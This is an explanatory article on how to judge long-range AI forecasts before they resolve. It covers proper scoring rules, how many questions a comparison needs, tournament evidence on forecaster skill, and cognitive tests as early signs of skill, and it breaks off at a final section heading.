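# Scoring long-range AI forecasts years before the questions resolve

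## Why is a long-range forecast hard to score?

A probability forecast is a number between 0 and 100% that represents how likely its author thinks an event is. Forecasters score these numbers against what happened, which they can do soon for tomorrow's rain or next month's election. Forecasts about artificial intelligence often concern years such as 2030 or 2040. Governments, AI companies and research funders have to act well before then, so they need a way to judge the forecasts, or the forecasters, before the outcomes are known.

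Suppose two people forecast whether an AI system will run a small company for a year without human help by the end of 2032. One says 70% and the other says 30%. Both know the field and can defend their number. The question's resolution, when its answer becomes known and the forecasts can be graded, may be six years away. The time between a forecast and its resolution is the forecast's horizon. How could we tell today which forecast is better?

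Disagreements this wide are common. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, covers estimates of when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive. AGI is roughly a system that does most economically valuable work at least as well as people do. Prediction markets and models based on computing power put its arrival in the 2030s. A 2023 survey of AI researchers gave a median of 2047 for a similar threshold, 13 years earlier than the previous year's survey. Some leaders of AI companies expect AGI within one to four years. Differing definitions account for part of the spread, but people with similar training, in the same organisations and looking at the same data, still reach very different dates.

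### Grading a forecast once the answer is in

The usual grade is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. If the milestone arrives in time, the 70% forecaster scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 and the 30% forecaster scores (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49. Lower is also better for the main alternative, the logarithmic score, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. The table also includes a crowd forecast, which is the mean, median or a weighted combination of many people's forecasts on one question. For these two people, the mean is 50%.

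| Forecast | Brier, event happens | Brier, it does not | Logarithmic, event happens | Logarithmic, it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 1.20 |
| 50% (crowd) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 30% | 0.49 | 0.09 | 1.20 | 0.36 |

Brier and logarithmic scores differ sharply for wrong forecasts near 0 or 100%. If an event happens after one person gave it a 1% chance and another gave it 0.1%, their Brier scores are almost the same, 0.980 and 0.998, but their logarithmic scores are 4.6 and 6.9. A forecaster who said 0% gets an infinite logarithmic penalty, so their average stays infinite however well they do later. The choice of score can also change how forecasters rank. In *Choosing a strictly proper scoring rule*, Merkle and Steyvers ranked ten forecasters who had all answered the same 21 questions about world events. The Brier and logarithmic rankings had a correlation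 of only 0.15, where 1 would mean the same order. One person, who made extreme forecasts that were sometimes wrong, ranked third by Brier score and last by logarithmic score. The correlation may not generalise from such a small group, but it is a reason not to read much into a forecaster's rank.

Both scores are proper scoring rules, which means that stating one's true belief gives the best expected score. For the Brier score the proof takes a line of algebra, and Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Foresight Arena*, a proposal for testing AI forecasters, set it out. Say a forecaster believes the chance is *q* and reports *p*. With probability *q* the event happens and the penalty is (1 − *p*)²; otherwise it is *p*². The expected penalty is therefore

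*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

The reported probability *p* appears only in the first term, which reaches its minimum of zero when *p* = *q*. Someone who believes 70% expects a penalty of 0.21 from reporting 70% and 0.30 from reporting 100%. If the penalty were the absolute gap between forecast and outcome instead of its square, the expected penalty would be 0.42 for reporting 70% and 0.30 for reporting 100%, so the forecaster would score better by exaggerating.

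No amount of skill can reduce the second term, *q*(1 − *q*). Even a forecaster who knows the exact chances will average 0.21 on events with a 70% chance, and 0.25 on coin flips. A raw Brier score depends heavily on how uncertain the questions were, so fair comparisons use the same questions for everyone.

Accuracy over many questions has two parts, neither of which can be measured from a single forecast. The first is calibration: of all the events to which a forecaster gives 70%, about 70% should happen, and likewise for every other probability. Calibration alone is easy to achieve. On a set of questions where half the events happen, a person who answers 50% every time is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.25, but gives no indication of which events are more likely. The second part is sorting the events that will happen from those that won't. A forecaster who says 80% for half of that set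 and 20% for the rest, and is right at those rates, is equally well calibrated but gets a better score, 0.16.

### How many questions does a comparison take?

If the milestone has arrived by 2032, the 70% forecaster will have a much better score. But the true chance may still have been 30%, since events with that chance happen three times in ten. After six years of waiting, an observer who began by thinking either forecaster equally likely to have the right number should only move from 50% to 70% confidence in the one who said 70%.

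Scoring more questions helps, but slowly. *Comparing Two Forecasters in an Ideal World* describes a simulation run by an employee of the forecasting platform Metaculus. One forecaster always knew the true chance of each event, and others reported it with random errors. A forecaster whose reports missed by 6.5 percentage points on average still beat the perfect one in about 24% of 50-question tournaments. The noisiest forecaster, with errors about twice as large when measured in log odds, won about 8% of the time.

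A standard formula gives the number of questions needed. Let both forecasters answer the same *n* questions, and for each question subtract one Brier score from the other. Call the true average difference *d* and the standard deviation of the differences *s*. The observed average then has a standard error of *s*/√*n*. By convention, analysts accept a difference as real if it lies at least 1.96 standard errors from zero, which chance alone would produce about one time in twenty. To have an 80% chance of clearing that bar, the true difference must lie a further 0.84 standard errors out, or 2.8 in all. Setting *d* equal to 2.8·*s*/√*n* and solving gives

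*n* = (2.8·*s*/*d*)².

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, derives the general version for comparing language models. For forecasters, plausible values are *s* = 0.2 and *d* = 0.02. Two forecasters would produce exactly these values if one always said 45% and the other always said 65% for events whose true chance is 50%. The first is clearly better, off by 5 points instead of 15, but establishing that takes (2.8 × 0.2/0.02)² = 784 questions. Halving the difference in skill to 0.01 quadruples the number to 3,136. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov get a lower figure, about 350 questions for a difference of 0.02, because they assume forecasts 15 points apart and use a one-sided test.

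If the two forecasters who say 70% and 30% disagreed that strongly on every question, and one of them always gave the true probability, only about 41 questions would be enough to tell which was better. With a six-year horizon, those questions would still take six years to resolve.

All these figures also hold only if the questions are independent, and AI questions rarely are. Whether a model passes some test by 2030, how much companies spend on chips and how many programmers lose their jobs all depend partly on the general pace of AI progress. A forecaster who guesses that pace correctly, perhaps by luck, will do well on all of them. Miller shows that on a reading test where many questions share a passage, allowing for the overlap made the standard error three times as large. The number of questions needed grows with the square of the standard error, so tripling the error would mean nine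 times as many questions of the same kind.

### What the forecasting tournaments could measure

The largest effort to collect enough resolved questions began in 2011, when IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, sponsored a forecasting tournament among five university groups. The winner was the Good Judgment Project, run by Barbara Mellers, Philip Tetlock and others from the University of Pennsylvania and elsewhere. It recruited volunteers with at least a bachelor's degree and asked them about world events, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 1 January 2012. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) reports 199 questions over the first two years. *Individual foresight* (Schuler, Murmann and colleagues, 2025) reports 498 questions and 9,694 forecasters over four years.

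After the first year, the project picked out the top 2%, 60 people, called them superforecasters and put them to work together in elite teams, where they kept their lead. It could find them with far fewer than 784 questions because the gaps were much larger than 0.02. For forecasts made midway through a question's life in the second year, superforecasters averaged a Brier score of about 0.10, and untrained people working alone averaged about 0.20. (The project used a version of the score that runs from 0 to 2, so these are half the published figures.) With *s* at 0.2, about 31 questions would be enough to detect a difference of that size. Some of the gap came from the teamwork, however, and telling one superforecaster from another would still take hundreds of questions.

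The tournament's questions stayed open for 102 days on average and never longer than 418. Even within that span, the average Brier score of untrained people working alone improved from 0.23 in a question's first week to 0.13 in its last. Schuler and colleagues point out that a plain average of Brier scores can therefore favour people who wait for more news before they answer. A good score at three months is also no direct evidence of accuracy at six years. Tetlock's earlier research gave some reason to doubt long-range accuracy. In 1988 he asked professionals about events up to five years ahead, such as a peaceful end to apartheid, and they often struggled to beat simple statistical models or even chance (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015, *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*).

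Forecasts of AGI are even harder to score because it is a one-time event that has not happened, so nobody has a record of forecasting it. Sarma and colleagues add that a person may be well calibrated on short-term, precisely worded questions, such as whether a model will exceed a given test score within the year, but badly calibrated on long-term, vague ones. They also see no empirical basis for deciding how much weight to give AI researchers, who know the subject, relative to superforecasters, who know how to forecast.

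*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) gives the fullest statement of the problem. It argues that forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to threats to humanity's survival, including AI, because of "slow accuracy feedback and elusive proxies for long-run outcomes". Organisers face a trade-off between rigour and relevance. Questions about 2040 plainly matter, but their answers will come too late to correct anyone's policy. Organisers can ask about next year instead and get a clear answer, but its bearing on 2040 is open to dispute.

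They also tried to work out how far ahead a forecast is most useful, because a longer horizon lowers accuracy but leaves more time to act. They had to guess how quickly accuracy falls, writing that "no one yet knows how fast predictive links will fade." In their more pessimistic version, a forecast nine years out keeps about 42% of its short-term accuracy, and the most useful horizon is five to ten years. In the more optimistic version, which assumes that forecasters get some form of quick feedback, it keeps 73%, and the most useful horizon is 20 to 40 years.

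### What an early score has to do

Karger and colleagues proposed supplementing accuracy with early scores. An early score is any measure of a forecaster's quality that is available before the question of interest resolves. They were mostly interested in intersubjective scores, which compare a forecaster with other forecasters instead of with the outcome. They called these "silver-standard" measures, with accuracy as the gold standard.

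People want early scores for different purposes, and a score that works for one may not work for the others. A funder deciding whom to hire, for example, only needs a score that ranks better forecasters above worse ones, even if none of them is good in absolute terms.

A tournament organiser has to give forecasters an incentive. Someone who will learn the result in 2032 has little reason to spend a weekend on the question now, so the score has to come soon, and careful, honest forecasting has to be the best way to improve it. A proper scoring rule guarantees that honesty is the best strategy only when the score depends on the real outcome. If the score depends on something else, the organiser needs a new argument that honesty is still the best strategy. Organisers may also be tempted to make the rule improper on purpose, because underestimating a catastrophe does the world far more harm than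 overestimating it. Karger and colleagues would keep the rule proper, so that policymakers get forecasts they can believe are sincere and can then allow for that asymmetry themselves.

Someone who reads a forecast of "70% by 2032" wants to know whether to rely on the number. The best of a hundred forecasters may still predict no better six years ahead than someone quoting a historical average, and a sincere, hard-working forecaster may be wrong.

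Karger and colleagues proposed to trust an intersubjective score only if it reduces random variation in the estimates, reduces bias or helps predict real outcomes. The last condition matters most, because a panel can settle on a steady number and still be wrong. The test for any early score is therefore whether the people or forecasts it favours later prove more accurate, on the subject and over the time horizon of interest. If a measure picks out good forecasters on 100-day questions about elections, it still needs separate evidence that it works for questions about AI in 2032. A reader who wants to rely on the forecasts also needs to know how large their errors were and whether a simple baseline would have done as well.

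Researchers have proposed several early scores and related checks. Some rate the forecaster by their record on short-range questions or by a test of reasoning and knowledge. Others compare a forecast with the crowd's, reward people for predicting what another capable group will say (reciprocal scoring), or pay them according to a later forecast on the same question. Consistency checks test whether a forecaster's answers to related questions can all be right together. Pastcasting tests a forecaster, usually an AI system, on past events whose outcomes it has not seen. Intermediate questions resolve soon and are meant to be informative about the distant outcome. The record on short-range questions has by far the most data behind it.

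## Does accuracy on short questions carry over to long ones?

The most natural way to choose between forecasters is to compare their accuracy on questions that have already resolved. Using that record as an early score for a question about 2032 assumes that their accuracy came from skill and not just luck, and that the same skill still helps when the answer is years away. Researchers have good evidence that forecasting skill exists and lasts for months, but very few have been able to test whether it lasts for years.

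### How stable is forecasting skill?

Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu (2021), in *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, studied a later IARPA tournament, the Hybrid Forecasting Competition. Its 2018 season had 326 volunteers and 188 questions, such as who would win Mexico's presidential election and what gold would cost on a certain day. The questions stayed open for 68 days on average. The researchers sorted them by resolution date, split the list in half and scored everyone on each half. Scores in the two halves had a correlation of 0.36 when the researchers compared each person with others who answered the same questions, and 0.40 when they also adjusted for how long before resolution people had made their forecasts.

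The 2019 season had 398 questions, open for 87 days on average, and 547 paid workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. This time the two correlations were 0.54 and 0.60. One likely reason they were higher is that each person answered about 55 questions instead of 14, so luck had less influence on their averages.

If scores roughly follow a bell curve and the correlation is 0.4, whichever of two randomly chosen forecasters did better in the first half has a 63% chance of doing better in the second half as well. With a correlation of 0.6, the chance is 70%. A track record is therefore a weak basis for choosing between two individuals, but it works better for choosing or weighting a group. When Himmelstein and colleagues gave more weight to people with good records in the 2018 season, the crowd's Brier score on later questions improved from 0.27 to between 0.24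 and 0.25 (on the 0-to-2 scale). The Good Judgment Project also chose its superforecasters by track record. Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023) note that it used a single measure, a person's rank after a season of about nine months and more than 100 questions.

A forecaster's record has to be fairly long before it predicts later accuracy well. Among the 2018 volunteers, the number of forecasts people had made predicted their later accuracy better than their past scores did until about 40 questions had resolved. The scoring method also matters. Himmelstein and colleagues used people's activity and their results on the first 60 questions to predict their results on the last 64. The predictions had a correlation of 0.28 with the actual results using plain average accuracy, and 0.41 using item response theory, a method from educational testing that gives more weight to the questions that best separate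 strong candidates from weak ones.

All of this concerns questions about world events that resolved within months, and Himmelstein and colleagues leave open whether it holds in other fields. *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019), published by the grantmaking foundation Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), gives some evidence for horizons of about a year, taken from an unpublished Good Judgment Project report. The report measured accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that an event that happened had received a higher probability than one that did not, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing and 1 is perfect. At 375 days before a question closed, ordinary forecasters did about as well as guessing. Superforecasters did much better, and roughly as well as they did at 125 days.

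If that pattern continued, the best forecasters' accuracy would fall fairly slowly over longer horizons, which Open Philanthropy calls compatible with the data. But few of the tournament's questions stayed open for 375 days, so the result at that horizon must come from a small and perhaps unusual set.

### Why old long-range forecasts are little help

Open Philanthropy tried to find out how accurate past long-range forecasts had been. It looked for studies that had systematically checked large collections of forecasts made at least ten years ahead, and found only a few, of which it lists four. It then paid the researchers behind one of them to do a new study. It concluded that it could learn little of value from any of this work.

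Many of the forecasts were too vague to score. One from 1964 was that reliable weather forecasts would be in use sometime between 1972 and 1988, but it did not define "reliable." Another from the same year was that sophisticated, "high-IQ" machines would exist by 2000. Precise forecasts could also be hard to check. In 1980 someone predicted that 400 cities would have more than a million people in 2000, but the researchers found figures only for other years.

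Forecasters also rarely gave probabilities, so nobody can check their calibration. There was usually no baseline, such as a trend line or a poll of educated people from the same year, so nobody can say how hard the questions were. The forecasters had little reason to try hard because, as far as Open Philanthropy could tell, the organisers of even the best-known exercises never checked the results.

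The new study also had problems. It treated every forecast as a claim that something would first happen around a certain year, which led to some odd verdicts. Open Philanthropy advises against drawing major conclusions from the study, though the collected forecasts may be useful to someone with a better way of grading them.

### Why distant questions can look easier

Forecasting websites avoid some of these problems, because their users state probabilities on questions that someone later resolves. Two have records going back several years. PredictionBook, which opened in 2008, let anyone post a question and judge the outcome. Metaculus, which opened in 2015, has moderators and stricter rules, and combines its users' forecasts into a community prediction that gives more weight to recent ones. Long-range forecasts are rare even on these sites. Of 47,548 PredictionBook forecasts on questions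 that had resolved by 2021, only 1,369 had horizons of more than five years.

On PredictionBook, forecasts made more than five years ahead had a better average Brier score (0.140) than those made less than a year ahead (0.162). On Metaculus, there was no clear relation between how long a question ran and how well people did on it. Yet on both sites, early forecasts tended to be worse than late forecasts on the same question.

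This happens because long and short questions differ in difficulty. Suppose a site has two kinds of question. The short ones ask about close contests three months away, and half of the events happen. The long ones ask whether something dramatic will happen within five years, such as a certain country leaving the European Union, and a tenth of the events happen. When the questions open, forecasters know only these rates, so they say 50% on every short question and 10% on every long one.

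Forecasters then learn more. With a month left on the short questions, they say 70% for half of them and 30% for the other half, and are right at those rates. With a year left on the long questions, they say 40% for a fifth of them and 2.5% for the rest, and again are right at those rates. Their average Brier scores are:

| Questions | When they open | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Short, half of the events happen | 0.25 (three months ahead) | 0.21 (one month ahead) |
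| Long, a tenth of the events happen | 0.09 (five years ahead) | 0.07 (one year ahead) |

Forecasts on both kinds of question improve as the date approaches, but a forecast made five years ahead on a long question still has a much better Brier score (0.09) than one made a month ahead on a short question (0.21). The five-year forecasters showed no skill, since they gave every question the same 10%. They scored well because rare events have a small *q*(1 − *q*), the part of the Brier score that skill cannot reduce.

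One remedy is to subtract each question's average score from the score of every forecast on it, so that each forecast is compared only with others on the same question. After this adjustment, forecasts made further ahead score worse on both PredictionBook and Metaculus, although the relation is very weak.

The websites' calibration data are more useful for judging long-range forecasts. On both sites, events happened less often than people expected, and the gap was larger for forecasts made further ahead. The Metaculus community prediction was very well calibrated for forecasts made within a year of resolution but too high for longer ones. For PredictionBook users with at least 25 forecasts, the best-fitting correction would lower a 70% forecast to 64% if it was made less than a year ahead and to 49% if made more than five years ahead. This correction is crude, and long-range forecasts were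 still poorly calibrated after it was applied to the half of the data not used to fit it. But even PredictionBook's most practised users overestimated in this way, so forecasters who are well calibrated on short questions may not be on long ones.

It is less clear why people overestimated. Most PredictionBook questions asked whether a particular event would happen, and people may be reluctant to give a very low probability to something plausible that still has years to occur. If so, the error depends on the kind of question, and marking down every long-range forecast by the same amount would be a mistake.

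### Forecasts of world politics over 25 years

The longest-range forecasts with proper probabilities come from two small exercises that Tetlock ran in 1988 and 1997 and could not finish grading until 2022. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) reports the results. Thirteen people in 1988 and 34 in 1997 estimated the probability that each country on a list would openly become a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group did the same for 40 possible border changes, including secessions. The researchers chose subjects that change slowly, to give forecasters a fair chance.

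They used Brier scores to compare specialists in each subject with well-educated generalists, and both groups with a baseline that always gave the true frequency of change for the question's horizon. The baseline is hard to beat because nobody could have known those frequencies in advance.

| Subject and horizon | Specialists | Generalists | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 5 years | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
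| Nuclear weapons, 10 years | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Nuclear weapons, 25 years | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Borders, 5 years | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Borders, 10 years | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Borders, 25 years | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.17 |

The nuclear specialists did well even at 25 years, giving an average of 72% to the countries that went on to declare themselves nuclear powers and 9% to the others. The generalists gave 52% and 13%. *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (2024), the same researchers' reply to commentaries, reports that the specialists' AUC fell only from 0.98 at 5 years to 0.97 at 25, while the generalists' fell from 0.93 to 0.89. On borders, specialists had no advantage, and the AUC of both groups fell from 0.86 to 0.75. Forecasters beat the border baseline by about a third at 5 years but only by about an eighth at 25.

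Tetlock and colleagues suggest that accuracy declines more slowly for people who are more accurate early on. If so, short records would be more useful for judging long-range forecasts. But their three horizons overlap, since an event that happens within five years has also happened within 25. Pakistan's 1998 nuclear tests count in favour of everyone who gave them a high probability in 1997, at all three horizons. North Korea's 2006 test was the only nuclear outcome more than ten years after the forecasts, and only for the 13 people who had answered in 1988. The specialists also earned credit for the many countries that never built a bomb, but there is very little evidence that they could predict a change 25 years ahead.

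The border questions are a better test of this, because four of the nine changes came after more than ten years. The average error on them doubled between the 10-year and 25-year horizons.

The study also compared people by expertise, not by their early scores, so it doesn't directly show whether the person who did best over five years also did best over 25.

The choice of questions affects how impressive the results look. Specialists gave Iran a 52% chance of becoming a nuclear power within 25 years, slightly more than the generalists' 46%, and it did not become one. In their reply, Tetlock and colleagues say that expertise would have had close to zero value if all the nuclear questions had been as hard as Iran. They list many weaknesses, including that forecasters spent only about a minute on each country and could answer only in steps of 10 percentage points, so 65% of all answers were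 zero. They also accept the charge of "loading the methodological dice" by asking easy questions about a calm period of history.

The political scientist Daniel Treisman, whose commentary Tetlock and colleagues discuss, argues that expertise helps most when events have regular causes that outsiders do not easily see. This could explain why it helped with one subject and not the other. A country that wants nuclear weapons needs certain materials, skills and motives, and specialists can check for them. Borders change for too many different reasons to check in this way. Distant AI milestones probably vary in the same respect. The computing power of the largest AI systems may follow a trend that specialists understand, while an international agreement on AI depends on political events that they may be no better than others at predicting.

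The 1997 group also forecast nuclear war. On average, the nuclear specialists put the chance of one within ten years at 5%, and the others put it at 13%. No nuclear war happened, so the specialists scored better. If one had happened in those ten years, the specialists' average Brier score on the 10-year and 25-year questions would have been 0.85, worse than the others' 0.73. Until a disaster happens, the people who gave it a low probability have the best records, whether they understood the risk or were just lucky. This seriously limits how well we can judge forecasts of an AI catastrophe.

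### How luck can hide a real link

A direct test would score the same people on many short-range and many long-range questions and measure how closely the two sets of scores agree. Luck affects both sets of scores, so they might agree only weakly even if short-range and long-range skill were closely related.

Statisticians can work out how much agreement to expect. Treat each person's score as skill plus luck. The reliability of a set of scores is the share of the variation between people that comes from skill. It can be estimated by giving the same people two similar sets of questions and correlating the results, as Himmelstein and colleagues did with the halves of each season. Luck makes people's scores more spread out. But as long as luck on the short questions has nothing to do with luck on the long ones, it does nothing to make the two sets of scores agree. This gives

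observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of short scores × reliability of long scores).

Suppose the true correlation between short-range and long-range skill is 0.5, and the short-range scores have a reliability of 0.6 and the long-range scores 0.4. The observed correlation would then be 0.5 × √(0.6 × 0.4), or about 0.24. A study would need about 130 forecasters to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation that small, compared with about 30 if it could measure skill perfectly. Tetlock's larger group had 34 people, and finding no link in a group that size is weak evidence that none exists.

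In principle, researchers can use the formula in reverse to recover the true correlation from the observed one. But they need to know how reliable the long-range scores are, which requires many resolved long-range questions per person, and almost nobody has that many. Researchers who guess the reliability instead will overstate the true correlation if their guess is too low.

Luck can also make the link between short-range and long-range accuracy look too strong. Many AI questions depend on the general pace of progress, so one lucky guess about that pace can raise both of a person's scores, which the formula assumes cannot happen. A better test would use short and long questions that do not depend on the same trend.

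### How much weight to give a short record

The evidence from outside AI gives a funder some reason to prefer people with good short-range records, as long as the records cover dozens of questions and compare people on the same questions. Skill clearly persists for months, and superforecasters seem to keep their advantage for about a year. The nuclear forecasts show that some people can stay ahead of others for a decade on a suitable subject, but nobody has shown that a short-range record identifies them.

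The preference should be mild. Someone two standard deviations above average on short questions is in roughly the top 2%. With the same illustrative numbers, a true correlation of 0.5 and a reliability of 0.6 for the short scores, their expected long-range skill is 2 × 0.5 × √0.6, or about 0.8 standard deviations above average. That would put them ahead of about 78% of forecasters, which is a useful advantage but far from the top 2%. The 0.5 is only a guess, and with a true correlation of 0.2 they would be ahead of about 62%.

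A forecaster's record on short questions may suggest that they are better than most, but it is less help in deciding whether to rely on their forecast of "70% by 2032". The PredictionBook and Metaculus data show that forecasts can become less well calibrated as the horizon grows. To know how far to adjust the 70%, we would need results from similar questions with similar horizons.

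## Can a short test stand in for a track record?

Building a track record takes months, and many people with views on AI in 2032 have never entered a forecasting tournament. A funder who needs forecasters this week could give applicants a test instead. Mellers and colleagues studied 743 volunteers from the Good Judgment Project and found that those who did better on reasoning puzzles and political quizzes tended to forecast better, but the links were weak. Newer tests, some designed with forecasting in mind, have shown much stronger links.

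### The Forecasting Proficiency Test

Mark Himmelstein, Ezra Karger, Philip Tetlock and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute developed a one-hour test that combines real forecasting questions with puzzles. They first described it in 2024 in *The Forecasting Proficiency Test* and have since revised the paper.

One forecasting question in *Measuring Forecasting Proficiency*, by Setti, Feuerstahler and colleagues, is how much US food prices would rise in the 12 months to May 2024. People answer with five numbers in rising order. Each is a quantile, a value that the outcome has a stated chance of falling below. For example, someone might think there is a 50% chance that the rise will be less than 2% and a 90% chance that it will be less than 3.5%.

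The score penalises each number for its distance from the outcome. In the standard version of this rule, the penalty is that distance multiplied by the quantile's level if the outcome is above the number, and by one minus that level if it is below. If the outcome is 2.5%, the penalty for the 90% number of 3.5% is 0.1 × 1 = 0.1. If the outcome is 4.5%, the penalty is 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, because the forecaster had called such a large rise unlikely. Like the Brier score, this rule is proper. Setti and colleagues also divide each error by the standard deviation of the series' past values, so that they can compare errors about food prices with errors about petrol prices, for example.

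The puzzles test three main skills, including extending a pattern (for instance, by finding the missing number in a series) and reasoning about probability. Many people make a probability mistake that psychologists call denominator neglect. They would rather have 9 chances in 100 of winning a prize than 1 in 10, because 9 is more than 1.

A third kind tests how people update on evidence. In a typical puzzle, one bag holds 70% red chips and 30% blue, and another holds the reverse. Someone picks a bag at random and draws three red chips and one blue, returning each chip before the next draw. Each red chip multiplies the odds that this is the mostly red bag by 0.7/0.3, and each blue chip divides them by the same amount. The final odds are (7/3)², or about 5.4 to 1, a probability of 84%. *The Forecasting Proficiency Test* reports that sensitivity to base rates and this kind of updating both help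 predict accuracy after allowing for general intelligence.

According to the latest version of the paper, the whole test explains 75% of the variance in people's accuracy, which is a measure of how much their accuracy differs. The share explained is the square of the correlation, so the correlation is about 0.87. In an earlier version, the whole test explained just over 60% of the variance, and the puzzles alone explained about 40%.

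People can finish the test in an hour, but only the puzzle score is ready the same day. Nobody can grade the forecasting questions until they resolve, a month or more later.

The 75% also comes from a fairly easy kind of prediction. The 1,194 people in the main sample took part in seven weekly sessions, five of which included forecasting. According to Setti and colleagues, the study planned to use forecasts from the second, fourth and sixth sessions to predict accuracy in the first and seventh. The last session came a month before the questions resolved, so even the earliest forecasts were made only about ten weeks ahead. Forecasts made so close together may also share some luck, which would inflate the figure.

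### Do coherent people forecast better?

Ho, Budescu and Himmelstein (2025), in *Measuring probabilistic coherence to identify superior forecasters*, took a narrower approach with the Coherence Forecasting Scale, a questionnaire on how well people understand and apply the rules of probability. One rule is that two events together can't be more likely than either one alone. For example, someone would break this rule by putting the chance of a recession next year at 30% and the chance of both a recession and a stock-market crash at 40%.

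There is reason to expect coherent people to be more accurate, because removing a contradiction between forecasts improves their average score without any new knowledge of the world. Suppose someone gives a 60% chance that an event will happen and a 60% chance that it won't. Whatever happens, one forecast will have a Brier score of 0.16 and the other 0.36, for an average of 0.26. Lowering both forecasts to 50% guarantees a slightly better average of 0.25. But coherence is far from enough for accuracy, since a person who says 50% to both versions of every question is perfectly coherent.

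In three tournaments that rewarded accuracy, Ho and colleagues found that people who scored higher on the scale forecast better. The scale also predicted accuracy better than every other personal trait they measured. Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023) report in *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* that, in one group of 75 people who forecast 11 events, the correlation with accuracy was 0.50 for the full 18-item scale and 0.39 for a 9-item version. In the same research, number series had a correlation of 0.34, and two short tests of numeracy and reflection had 0.28 each. With only 75 people, a measured correlation of 0.50 is compatible with a true one from about 0.31 to 0.65, so the scale's lead over number series may be partly luck.

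### How few puzzles are enough?

A long set of puzzles wastes time if most of them reveal little about the person taking them. In *Identifying good forecasters via adaptive cognitive tests*, Merkle, Petrov and colleagues (2024) looked for the most useful ones. They gave a set of tests with 20 scores to 170 people recruited on Facebook, who also answered 15 forecasting questions. One of the tests was the Cognitive Reflection Test. In its best-known item, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs $1 more than the ball, and the test-taker has to work out the price of the ball. The answer that comes to mind is 10 cents, but the right answer is 5 cents.

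The full set of tests took about 103 minutes, and the average score correlated with forecasting accuracy at 0.70. A 17-minute selection correlated at 0.61, and a 38-minute selection at 0.67. The researchers repeated the exercise with the 1,194 people from the proficiency project and got 0.67 for the full set, equivalent to 45% of the variance. This is close to the earlier estimate of 40% for puzzles alone.

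They also simulated an adaptive test. Everyone starts with the task most informative about an average person. After each task, a computer estimates the person's ability from the results so far and picks the remaining task that should add most to that estimate. The denominator-neglect puzzles came first, and scores on these alone correlated with accuracy at above 0.5. Half an hour of further testing could raise the correlation from 0.60 to 0.67, but after about an hour more tasks added almost nothing. The computer chose similar sequences for most people, so Merkle and colleagues suggest that a single fixed order might be enough.

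Applicants may already know the answers. Leech, Yagudin and Grilo report in *Rationality, superforecasting, and other psychometrics* (2023) that about half of new participants have seen the Cognitive Reflection Test before. If funders began hiring on these scores, people would have a reason to practise, and the correlations measured on people with nothing to gain from a high score might no longer hold.

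### How the tests compare with other signs

Atanasov and Himmelstein collected 89 correlations between forecasting accuracy and possible signs of skill from 16 papers. They sorted the signs into five families: past accuracy, closeness to other forecasters, behaviour while forecasting, disposition (which includes reasoning ability) and expertise. The median correlation was only 0.23. They also compared many of the signs on one dataset, from 515 people who had worked alone in the Good Judgment Project, because the papers used different people and questions. They randomly split each person's questions in half, measured past accuracy, closeness to the crowd and behaviour on one half, and checked them against accuracy on the other.

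The last column shows each correlation as the chance that the person who looks better on that sign is the more accurate of two people chosen at random. This again assumes that scores are roughly bell-shaped.

| Sign of skill | Family | Correlation with accuracy | Chance of picking the better of two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past accuracy | Accuracy | 0.74 | 77% |
| Closeness to the crowd forecast | Intersubjective | 0.60 | 70% |
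| The same, first forecasts only | Intersubjective | 0.52 | 67% |
| Changing forecasts in small steps | Behaviour | 0.45 | 65% |
| Changing forecasts often | Behaviour | 0.32 | 60% |
| Reasoning tests | Disposition | 0.27 | 59% |
| Open-mindedness questionnaire | Disposition | 0.10 | 53% |
| Political knowledge | Expertise | 0.10 | 53% |
| Self-rated expertise | Expertise | 0.00 | 50% |

Past accuracy comes first, as expected. Closeness to the crowd does surprisingly well for a measure that requires no outcomes. The two signs based on updating are also available before questions resolve, but people have to return to the same questions over weeks or months. These signs are also easy to fake, since anyone who knows that small, frequent updates look good can make them. The correlations don't show that making more of these updates would improve a forecast.

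Having an advanced degree had almost no correlation with accuracy (0.01). In separate research on clinical trials, doctors working on a trial were slightly worse than outside observers at predicting whether the treatment would work, though the difference could have been chance. These results are about politics and medicine, but they are a reason to consider more than credentials when choosing AI forecasters.

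Why did reasoning tests reach only 0.27 here, when Merkle and colleagues found 0.67? They used more tests and different forecasting questions, but the people also differed. Good Judgment Project volunteers were all graduates, and this analysis included only those who had returned to at least ten questions. Such a group probably varies less in reasoning ability than people recruited online. Suppose a test has a correlation *r* with accuracy in the general public, and a selected group's test scores are spread only *u* times as widely. If the test's relation to accuracy and the amount of luck stay the same, the correlation in the selected group is

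*ru*/√(1 − *r*² + *r*²*u*²).

A correlation of *r* = 0.67 would fall to 0.41 in a group with half the spread, and to 0.29 in a group with a third of the spread, which is close to what Atanasov and Himmelstein found. AI researchers and experienced forecasters are also selected groups, so a puzzle score is probably less useful for deciding which of them to trust than you would expect from the headline figures.

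### Why the best are hard to tell apart

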